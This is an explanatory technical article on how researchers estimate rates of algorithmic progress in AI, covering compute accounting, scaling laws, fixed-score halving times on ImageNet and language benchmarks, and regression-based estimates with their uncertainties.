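# Statistical methods for estimating rates of algorithmic progress in AI

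## What is being estimated: training compute, performance and efficiency

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It comes from better network designs, training procedures and training data. Researchers cannot observe the saving directly, so they infer it from records of published models or from their own training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year.

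Laws that regulate only models above some amount of training compute depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, because the threshold has to come down as dangerous models need less compute to train. Forecasts of whether AI systems doing AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration also depend on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) traced 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all the other inputs combined. That rate mainly measured the efficiency of running models, with training estimates as a cross-check.

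### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. Developers often keep it to themselves, but two other numbers give a good approximation. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the network. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the network processes in training. Then

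C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four. The count leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of text a model reads at once. It also leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, though most later work includes them.

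DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula's estimate is about an eighth lower, which is a small error by the standards of this field.

### Loss and the scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats the same quantity as a measure of compression, because a model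 that predicts text well can also compress it well.

Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. They also describe a model at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems or write code.

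Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. Most of the statistical work on algorithmic progress starts from the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, recovered them at full precision.

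For any compute budget there is a best split between parameters and tokens. If developers always choose it, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls in proportion to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β), as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lays out. With the values above, γ is about 0.155, so halving the reducible loss takes nearly ninety times the compute. This makes efficiency estimates very sensitive to small differences in loss. Around Gopher's level of performance, a discrepancy of 0.01 in the loss, which a change in evaluation procedure could easily produce, corresponds to about a quarter more compute.

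### Efficiency as a shift of the curve

On a plot of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve for a fixed method rises to the right. A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left. Algorithmic progress is this leftward shift. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses this picture in Anson Ho's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

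The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. If an innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its gain is 2. Multiplying a model's physical training compute by the gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

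The Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.97 for Gopher's size and data. But Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. According to the same law, a model of about 23 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.0 × 10²³. This better split of compute between parameters and data therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.1. A developer who used the full 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP with the better split would have an effective compute of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured relative to Gopher's split.

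The gain of 3.1 is a prediction from a fitted curve, so it depends on the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* re-estimated the five constants and got noticeably different values (β, for instance, rises from 0.285 to 0.366), which reduce the predicted gain to 2.0. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculated a gain of 2 to 4 for the same innovation, depending on model size. The gain is therefore uncertain by a factor of 1.5 or more, even though rebalancing parameters and text is a simple change and the formula rests on hundreds of controlled runs.

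Effective compute is popular because it puts hardware, spending and algorithms on one scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from larger spending and 3× from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10× a year. Only the 3× is algorithmic progress. The multiplication assumes that the old and new algorithms have parallel scaling curves, so that a gain measured at one compute budget holds at every other. This assumption looks false for some of the most important innovations.

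### A residual

Algorithms and compute improved together in the historical record, so researchers can estimate how much of the improvement in capability the growth of compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the way economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In the simplest version, capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A is capability divided by T.

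An error in measured compute therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that in one year models improved as much as they would have with the old methods and twelve times the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses compute growth of 4.1× a year for notable models, which would leave 2.9× for algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5× for the most compute-intensive models, which would leave 2.4×.

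The residual also includes any factor that was not measured. The largest is better training data. Ho and colleagues say that their method cannot separate improvements in data quality from improvements in how models use data, and most estimates of "algorithmic" progress include both. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. Such a figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so an estimate that counts only the small model's compute will show a very large gain in efficiency.

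A trend in loss alone does not measure algorithmic progress. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that since early 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs, better methods or both could produce this acceleration, and separating them requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

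### Halving times and yearly factors

Some authors report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. Effective compute doubles in the same time if physical compute is held constant. Others report the factor by which the required compute falls in a year. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h).

| Halving time | Reduction per year | Reduction over five years |
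|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 180× |
| 6 months | 4× | 1,000× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 100,000× |
| 2 months | 64× | 1 billion× |

Taking the nth root of a total change over n years gives the yearly factor. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The seventh root of 700 is about 2.5, so the rate is about 2.5× a year, which halves the training time about every nine months. Economists tend to express the rate as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, in "log points". Tadepalli's baseline of 0.92 log points is also about 2.5× a year.

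The choice of unit affects how uncertain a result looks. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. As a yearly factor, the estimate is 2.7×, with an interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. The slow end of the interval is farther from the estimate when measured in months, but the fast end is farther when measured in yearly factors. Compounded over five years, the two ends differ by a factor of more than 500.

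### Kinds of evidence, and the choices behind a rate

Observational estimates use models that developers trained for their own purposes. The researcher collects each model's training compute, performance and date, and fits a trend. Ho and colleagues assembled about 231 usable models from some 200 papers. Such data cover many years and include the large models people care about, but nobody assigned the compute at random. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the estimate can be biased if developers choose their compute budgets based on how good their methods are and the dataset does not record the quality of those methods.

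In experimental estimates, researchers train their own models with the old method and the new one, holding everything else fixed. This removes the selection problem but limits the scale of the experiments. Those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the paper's conclusions about models at 10²³ FLOP are extrapolations.

Estimates of progress depend on which models are compared. The trend for the best model at each date can differ from the trend for all models, and small models can follow a different trend from large ones. Estimates also depend on how performance is measured. An estimate based on pretraining loss excludes any gains from reinforcement learning, while one based on test scores includes some of those gains, along with any from tuning models to the tests.

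A gain also depends on the baseline, the reference algorithm it is measured against. For the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, Ho and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) over the mixture of other designs in their sample. They also quote a figure of 61 from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared the transformer with a single 2014 predecessor on English-to-French translation. The two figures use different baselines and different tasks.

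Resource use may be measured in operations, hours or dollars, and the conversion formula can mislead because it can put any two trends into the same units. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) presents two well-known figures together. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The cost of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. These figures convert to 1.7× and about 17× a year. The paper warns against comparing them directly, since the second concerns the cost of using a finished model, and a price can fall because chips got cheaper or because a seller accepted a lower profit margin.

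## Counting the compute needed to reach a fixed score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. A researcher picks a benchmark and a score, then trains models that reach the score or looks up published ones. The researcher notes each model's date and training compute, and keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier one. Plotting their compute on a logarithmic scale against date gives a falling line whose slope is the rate of progress.

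Two records are enough for a rough figure. If the required compute falls from C₀ to C₁ in T months, it halves log₂(C₀/C₁) times along the way, so

halving time = T / log₂(C₀/C₁).

The fixed-score method does not require a formula linking compute to performance. It compares the compute that old and new models need to reach the same score, so the shape of the curve at other scores does not matter. An estimate based on a scaling law can be wrong if the real curve has a different shape from the one the researcher assumed. Epoch AI calls the fixed-score method the "lines on a graph" approach.

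The method still assumes that the test stays equally hard, which is false if its questions leak into the training data. It also assumes that developers are trying to reach the score with little compute, because a record is only the least compute that anyone happened to use. Fitting a straight line adds the assumption that the rate of progress is constant. The estimate is for one level of performance, which usually means one range of training compute, so applying it to much larger models is an extrapolation.

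### AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), working at OpenAI, established the method for deep learning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They borrowed the idea from older parts of computer science, where researchers compare programs by the time they take to solve the same problems. In one of their precedents, commercial software for a class of optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware.

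Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in AI, as their target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top-5 accuracy (the share of test images for which the correct label was among its five best guesses) was 79.1%. They compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. They trained most of these themselves from open-source code, with the suggested settings and little tuning, and counted the compute each network had used when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy.

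The count multiplies three things: the operations needed to train on one image, the number of images, and the number of passes through them (called epochs). AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations to classify an image. Training on that image takes about three times as many, counting the backward pass. With 1.28 million images and 90 epochs, this comes to

3 × 0.77×10⁹ × 1.28×10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.66×10¹⁷ operations.

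EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, uses 0.39 billion operations per image and needed only 4 epochs:

3 × 0.39×10⁹ × 1.28×10⁶ × 4 ≈ 6.0×10¹⁵ operations.

The ratio is 44. (The paper prints the same digits, 266.1 and 6.0, but labels them "teraflop/s-days", a unit about 86 times too large. The mistake cancels out in the ratio.)

A 44-fold reduction is 5.46 halvings. Over seven years, that is one halving every 15.4 months. The paper gives 16 months, which is a reduction of about 1.7× a year. Its summary table lists the period as six years, which would mean one halving every 13 months.

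Six networks, including AlexNet, held the record at some point. The gain splits into needing fewer epochs and needing fewer operations per epoch:

| Network | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
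| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer training images to reach the target score that it used less compute in total. The ShuffleNets reduced total compute mainly by using little per image.

Some very good networks are missing from this list. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although it reached 87% with full training. ResNet-50, which ended at 93%, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to match it, because it was too big for such an easy target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, its efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy rose 2.1-fold. So part of the algorithmic progress recorded by this method comes from the availability of networks of about the right size for the chosen score.

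### How much the 44 could move

After 62 of its 90 training epochs, AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy, within 0.3 percentage points of the target, its final accuracy. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one, and a halving time about a tenth longer.

The training schedule mattered more. The standard recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the later networks passed AlexNet's level in the next epoch. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. The change often made a network 2 to 4 times more efficient at reaching the target, with no meaningful difference in its final accuracy. That is one or two of the five and a half total halvings in compute. A better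 schedule is arguably algorithmic progress too, but Hernandez and Brown were the first to design this one around AlexNet's score, and they did so for their measurement.

Other choices push the estimate down. The later networks were tuned little for this target, while AlexNet's developers had optimised it for exactly this level. The re-implemented AlexNet also probably started training from better initial values than the original. Counting only operations leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. Counting only the final training run, however, pushes the estimate up. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search over possible networks, and its 6.0×10¹⁵ operations exclude the compute for that search.

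None of these adjustments would lower the 44-fold gain to 4-fold or raise it to 4,000-fold, so the result is fairly solid for networks at AlexNet's level of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest AI experiments, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold since 2012. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, because it applies a gain measured on a modest image classifier to the largest game-playing and language systems of the day.

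Their few data points from other fields suggested faster progress. The transformer's 61-fold gain over its 2014 predecessor in translation took three years, a halving time of 6 months. The older system used 4.0×10¹⁹ operations and the transformer's full run used 3.3×10¹⁸, only 12 times fewer. But the transformer passed the older system's score about a fifth of the way through, and the gain of 61 counts compute only up to that point. Calculating it requires scores from throughout the training run, and researchers who work from published models usually know only the total compute and the final score.

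### Easy and hard targets

The estimated halving time also depends on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated halving times for five target scores on ImageNet. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. AlexNet scored about 63% on this measure.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time | Reduction per year |
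|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

Moving the target from 60% to 80% changes little. Moving it from 84% to 88% turns a plausible rate into an absurd one.

An old method's accuracy levels off as compute grows. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to a large set of published ImageNet models, in which accuracy is the product of two terms below 1, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training images. Their coefficients imply that the methods of 2012, trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images, would have needed about 50 times AlexNet's compute to reach 70% accuracy, about 100,000 times to reach 80%, and more than 400 million times to reach 84%. No amount of compute would have been enough to reach 88%, because the term for images caps accuracy at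 about 86%. Any later method that reaches 88% is therefore infinitely more efficient than AlexNet by this measure.

Those multiples lie far outside the data, and Erdil and Besiroglu caution against using the formula that way. But every curve that levels off has the same problem near its ceiling, where a slight improvement in the method greatly reduces the compute needed.

Nobody has trained a 2012 network with 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, so a real dataset has no data point for the old method. The series then starts with the first model that reached the score and leaves out the progress that made that model possible. Hernandez and Brown considered this the main weakness of their estimate. Their 44-fold figure excludes the progress that let AlexNet reach an accuracy no earlier system had. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system for playing video games, to the level of the Go program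 AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. They acknowledged that such comparisons sometimes produce an astronomical number without much meaning, and recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in those cases.

An easy target gives a long series of records but misses progress that appears only at higher scores, while a hard one gives a number that mostly reflects where the old curve flattened out. Hernandez and Brown also checked a second target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy, and were surprised to find almost the same halving time, 17 months. This is only limited reassurance, because ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is about 76%, which falls in the range where Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates also barely change.

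Near AlexNet's accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of about 7.7 months, less than half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for this gap, but it remains puzzling. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which makes progress look slow. However, the 7.7 months in their own table is for an equally low target. The second is that re-implementing an old network gives it the benefit of modern software libraries. Faster libraries shorten training but do not change the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted.

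A likelier explanation is that the two papers measure different things. Hernandez and Brown stopped training each network when it reached the target score and tracked the network that needed the least compute at each date. Erdil and Besiroglu's rates seem to come from their formula, because its coefficients reproduce the first four rows of the table to within a few percent. If so, the 7.7 months reflects the overall trend across published models, evaluated at a low score, rather than the trend among models that reached 60% with the least compute. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded networks found by automated search, such as EfficientNet, which holds the final record in Hernandez and Brown's study. Their overall estimate of 9 months has a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 to 25 months, so the two results do not contradict each other.

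### Language models and the problem of short gaps

No single benchmark has stayed useful for language models as long as ImageNet did for image classifiers, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their main estimate of algorithmic progress, about 6× a year, comes from a statistical model, and they checked it in an appendix using the fixed-score method.

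Exact ties on such a scale are rare, so they used bands 0.3 units wide. In each band they took the first model with known training compute, then looked for later models that had used less compute than any before them. Where at least three models qualified, they fitted a line. Ten bands gave yearly reductions in compute by factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. The median is a factor of 10 a year, a halving time of 3.6 months, but the range is so wide that they describe the method as quite unreliable.

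The two largest values come from overlapping bands, 1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6, which can share most of their models, so the values are not independent evidence of very fast progress.

The width of the bands is another source of error. According to the paper's main model, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about a sixfold difference in training compute with no change in method. Two models in the same band can therefore differ sixfold in compute just because one scores at the top and the other at the bottom. This probably exaggerates progress, since the models that set new records for low compute will tend to be the weaker ones in the band. Narrower bands would reduce the error but leave too few models to fit a line.

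Ho, Denain and colleagues also measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed amount of compute. The median was about 0.4 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. Converting this into a compute saving gives up the method's main advantage, because it requires an assumption about how capability grows with compute. With the slope from their main model, 0.4 units a year is equivalent to a saving of about 11× a year, close to the median they found by holding capability fixed. Epoch AI made a similar comparison between two models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both used the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on the knowledge test MMLU. This implies a saving of 2× to 5× a year, depending on how the difference in scores is converted into compute.

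Comparing models released close together can give badly wrong estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues present this case as a warning, because almost none of the saving can be the result of a month's research. OpenAI and xAI used different methods and made different choices about how much compute to use, and their release dates happened to be close together.

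This problem is general because converting a gap of T months to a yearly factor means raising the measured ratio to the power 12/T, which raises any error in the ratio to the same power. An estimate of a model's compute can easily be wrong by a factor of 2 when the developer has not published the figure. That error changes the yearly factor by 10% over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, but by a factor of 4,096 over one month. Using only record-setting models makes the problem worse, because a model is more likely to set a record if someone has underestimated its compute.

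Hernandez and Brown reported that OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota two months after the original had finished, and reached the same skill with one-fifth of the compute. That is a halving time of 25 days, or an improvement of more than 15,000× a year. But part of the original compute went into adapting to game updates during ten months of training, which the retrained system did not have to repeat. Hernandez and Brown warned that rates from one group over such short periods belong to a different regime from those of a whole research community over years.

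Longer series and more models help, but only to a degree. Taking the median across many score levels reduces the effect of outliers. The choice of average can matter a lot. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the median slope is 16× a year and a weighted mean is about 60×.

### Fixed-score results from 2026

The largest recent study of this kind, Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), measures prices instead of training compute. It tracks the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. Because this figure describes the price of using finished models, it cannot be used as the rate of algorithmic progress in training.

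Retraining a model to match GPT-2 is closer to the original method, because it measures the cost of reaching a fixed score. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2's result on a combination of 22 tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's training run in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. Much of that drop came from hardware, because *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing by ten leaves a 60-fold saving, or 1.8× a year, some of which comes from making fuller use of the chips. For a smaller model that competitors train to a fixed loss, the same paper estimates that the number of operations needed fell by about 1.6× a year.

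These rates are close to the 1.7× a year for AlexNet's accuracy and far below the median of 10× from the Rosetta Stone bands. AlexNet and GPT-2 are both easy targets by current standards, with records spanning seven years, while the bands cover harder targets over much shorter periods. The gap may arise because progress has sped up, because it is faster at higher levels of capability, or because short, noisy series produce larger estimates. Fixed-score data alone can hardly separate these explanations, because nobody could reach the hard targets in the early years.

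## Scaling laws with a term for the calendar year

An augmented scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, amount of training data and publication date. Researchers fit it to every published model with usable data, whereas a fixed-score estimate uses only the few models that set records. If later models outperform earlier ones of the same size that had the same amount of data, the date term captures the difference, which researchers convert into a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Epoch AI calls this method the "fancy statistics" approach.

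This method produced the field's most widely quoted rate, a halving time of about eight months for language models, or roughly 3× a year. The rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which MIRI calls the canonical paper on the subject.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

The derivation starts from the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms work as if they enlarged the network and its dataset. A network with N parameters, built with this year's methods, performs like a larger network built with the methods of some reference year. Let t be the number of years since the reference year. The effective quantities then grow exponentially:

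N_eff = N · e^(g_N·t)

D_eff = D · e^(g_D·t)

Putting them in place of N and D gives the equation to estimate:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b·t)

where a = α·g_N and b = β·g_D. Papers report L, N, D and the date, and the researcher looks for the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the reported ones.

The coefficients a and b show how fast the two penalties shrink each year when N and D stay the same. Algorithmic progress is a saving in resources, so they have to be converted with the scaling exponents: g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Effective parameters double when g_N·t reaches ln 2, and likewise for data, so the doubling times are

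T_N = (α/a) · ln 2

T_D = (β/b) · ln 2

Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. Its doubling time is

T_C = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^(−1)

Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. Then 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, so effective compute doubles every 8 months. Each year, effective parameters grow 1.41× and effective data 2×, so effective compute grows 2.8×.

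This formula holds exactly if developers always split their compute optimally. The lowest loss they can reach then depends only on the product of N_eff and D_eff, which grows at the rate g_N + g_D. Ho and colleagues also checked the formula numerically by calculating how much doubling compute would lower the loss, and then how long algorithmic progress would take to lower it by the same amount. They got 8.6 months, compared with 8.4 from the formula.

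The estimated rate of progress depends on the exponents as much as on the date coefficients. If β is small, extra data reduces loss only slightly, so matching even a modest yearly fall in loss would take many doublings of the dataset. Underestimating β by half therefore halves the estimate of T_D and makes progress look twice as fast.

### ImageNet: two S-shaped curves

Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same idea for image classifiers in 2022. Accuracy on ImageNet lies between 0 and 1, so they built their formula from the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from 0 to 1. Predicted accuracy P is the product of two sigmoids. With their fitted coefficients,

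P = σ(X) · σ(Z)

X = 0.889 + 0.159·t + 0.154·ln(compute)

Z = 1.783 + 0.019·t + 0.063·ln(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are multiples of the amounts AlexNet used. For AlexNet, the variable terms are all zero, so the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its actual 63%. Because the curves are multiplied, either too little compute or too few images can limit accuracy. When both curves are near 1, the error rate is approximately e^(−X) + e^(−Z), a sum of two power-law terms like those in the Chinchilla law.

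The doubling time follows from X. Doubling the compute raises X by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of progress raises it by 0.159, so progress matches a doubling of compute in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. Z also rises slightly each year, so the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls a little faster than that, which is how the same coefficients can produce the doubling time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy in Erdil and Besiroglu's table of target scores.

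Their published figure is 8.95 months, an average over 100 bootstrap samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. In yearly factors, the interval runs from 1.4× to 10×. For each bootstrap sample, researchers draw models at random from the dataset, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then fit the formula again. The spread of the results is a measure of uncertainty. These results were heavily skewed, which probably explains why their average is longer than 8.1 months. The paper also puts the growth of effective compute at 101% a year. This is a continuous rate, so it compounds to 2.7× a year, not 2×.

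Erdil and Besiroglu had limited data for so many coefficients. They extended an existing collection of 124 models and took at most three from any paper. Few papers reported training compute, so they estimated it from network design or from the hardware and training time, often assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. They also gave the coefficients prior distributions centred on zero, which keep a coefficient small unless the data clearly support a larger value. Without these priors, about 5% of the bootstrap samples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Several very different sets of coefficients could fit the data about equally well.

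### Language models: 231 models and 90 specifications

For language models, Ho and colleagues collected perplexity scores on three standard test texts, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 (both drawn from Wikipedia articles) and the older Penn Treebank. They found about 410 models in 226 papers, and measured the scores of 25 models themselves. About 231 models had a perplexity, a date, a parameter count and a dataset size. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, because near-copies would have made the result look more certain than it was. This limit removed about 50 more models.

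In the estimating equation, each test text can have its own constants, exponents or rate of progress, and progress can apply to parameters, data or both. Ho and colleagues tried 90 specifications, combining 15 versions of the equation with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that makes the model less likely to fit noise.

The specifications were compared by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one language model from the dataset, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing model's loss, and repeats this for every model. A specification with a small average squared error predicts well on data that was not used to fit it.

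Ho and colleagues chose version 7, in which A and B differ between test texts but the exponents and rates do not. It accounted for about 91% of the variation in held-out data. Version 10, with a separate rate for each text, had a marginally lower error (0.0485 against 0.0486), but it has two more coefficients and does not give a single rate. Both versions leave out the irreducible loss E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Adding E to version 7 increased the halving time only slightly, from 8.4 to 8.8 months.

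The halving time of 8.4 months is the median of 100 bootstrap fits, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best specifications gave 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. This interval is wider because it includes some of the uncertainty about which equation is right. As a rough check, the reported coefficients (a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040) give g_N = 0.06 and g_D = 0.90, and their sum implies a halving time of 8.7 months.

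The estimated halving time changed little when Ho and colleagues allowed for differences in vocabulary size (8.0 months) and for similarities between models from the same paper (8.1 months). It changed more when they redefined training data. Their main analysis sets D to the size of the dataset, regardless of how many passes the model made through it. But in the formula C ≈ 6ND, D counts every token processed, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes through a small dataset. When they counted tokens processed instead, and dropped the models with an unknown number of passes, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months.

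They also applied the fixed-score method to the same collection. The compute needed to match the language model Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. These halving times fall on both sides of 8.4 months, but the longest is about 2.5 times the shortest.

### Why 5 to 14 months became 2 to 22

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Both have a headline estimate of about 8 months, so it is easy to assume that the two intervals describe the same quantity. In fact the first is for the preferred equation alone, and the second is for many equations pooled. The NeurIPS version contains the numbers for a like-for-like comparison:

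| Halving time in months | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Pooled equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled equations, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

Ho and colleagues say the results changed because they rechecked the data and corrected errors, and because they pooled the specifications differently. The ten best specifications in the first version could include the same equation several times with different penalties. The new pool includes each equation once, with its best penalty, so it covers a wider range of equations.

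The corrections moved the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months, or from 2.7× to 3.9× a year, mostly because the scaling exponent β fell by only 0.01, from 0.040 to 0.030. The yearly fall in the data penalty, b, hardly changed (0.036 to 0.038). With a smaller β, each doubling of the dataset appears to lower the loss by less, so the same yearly improvement counts as more doublings.

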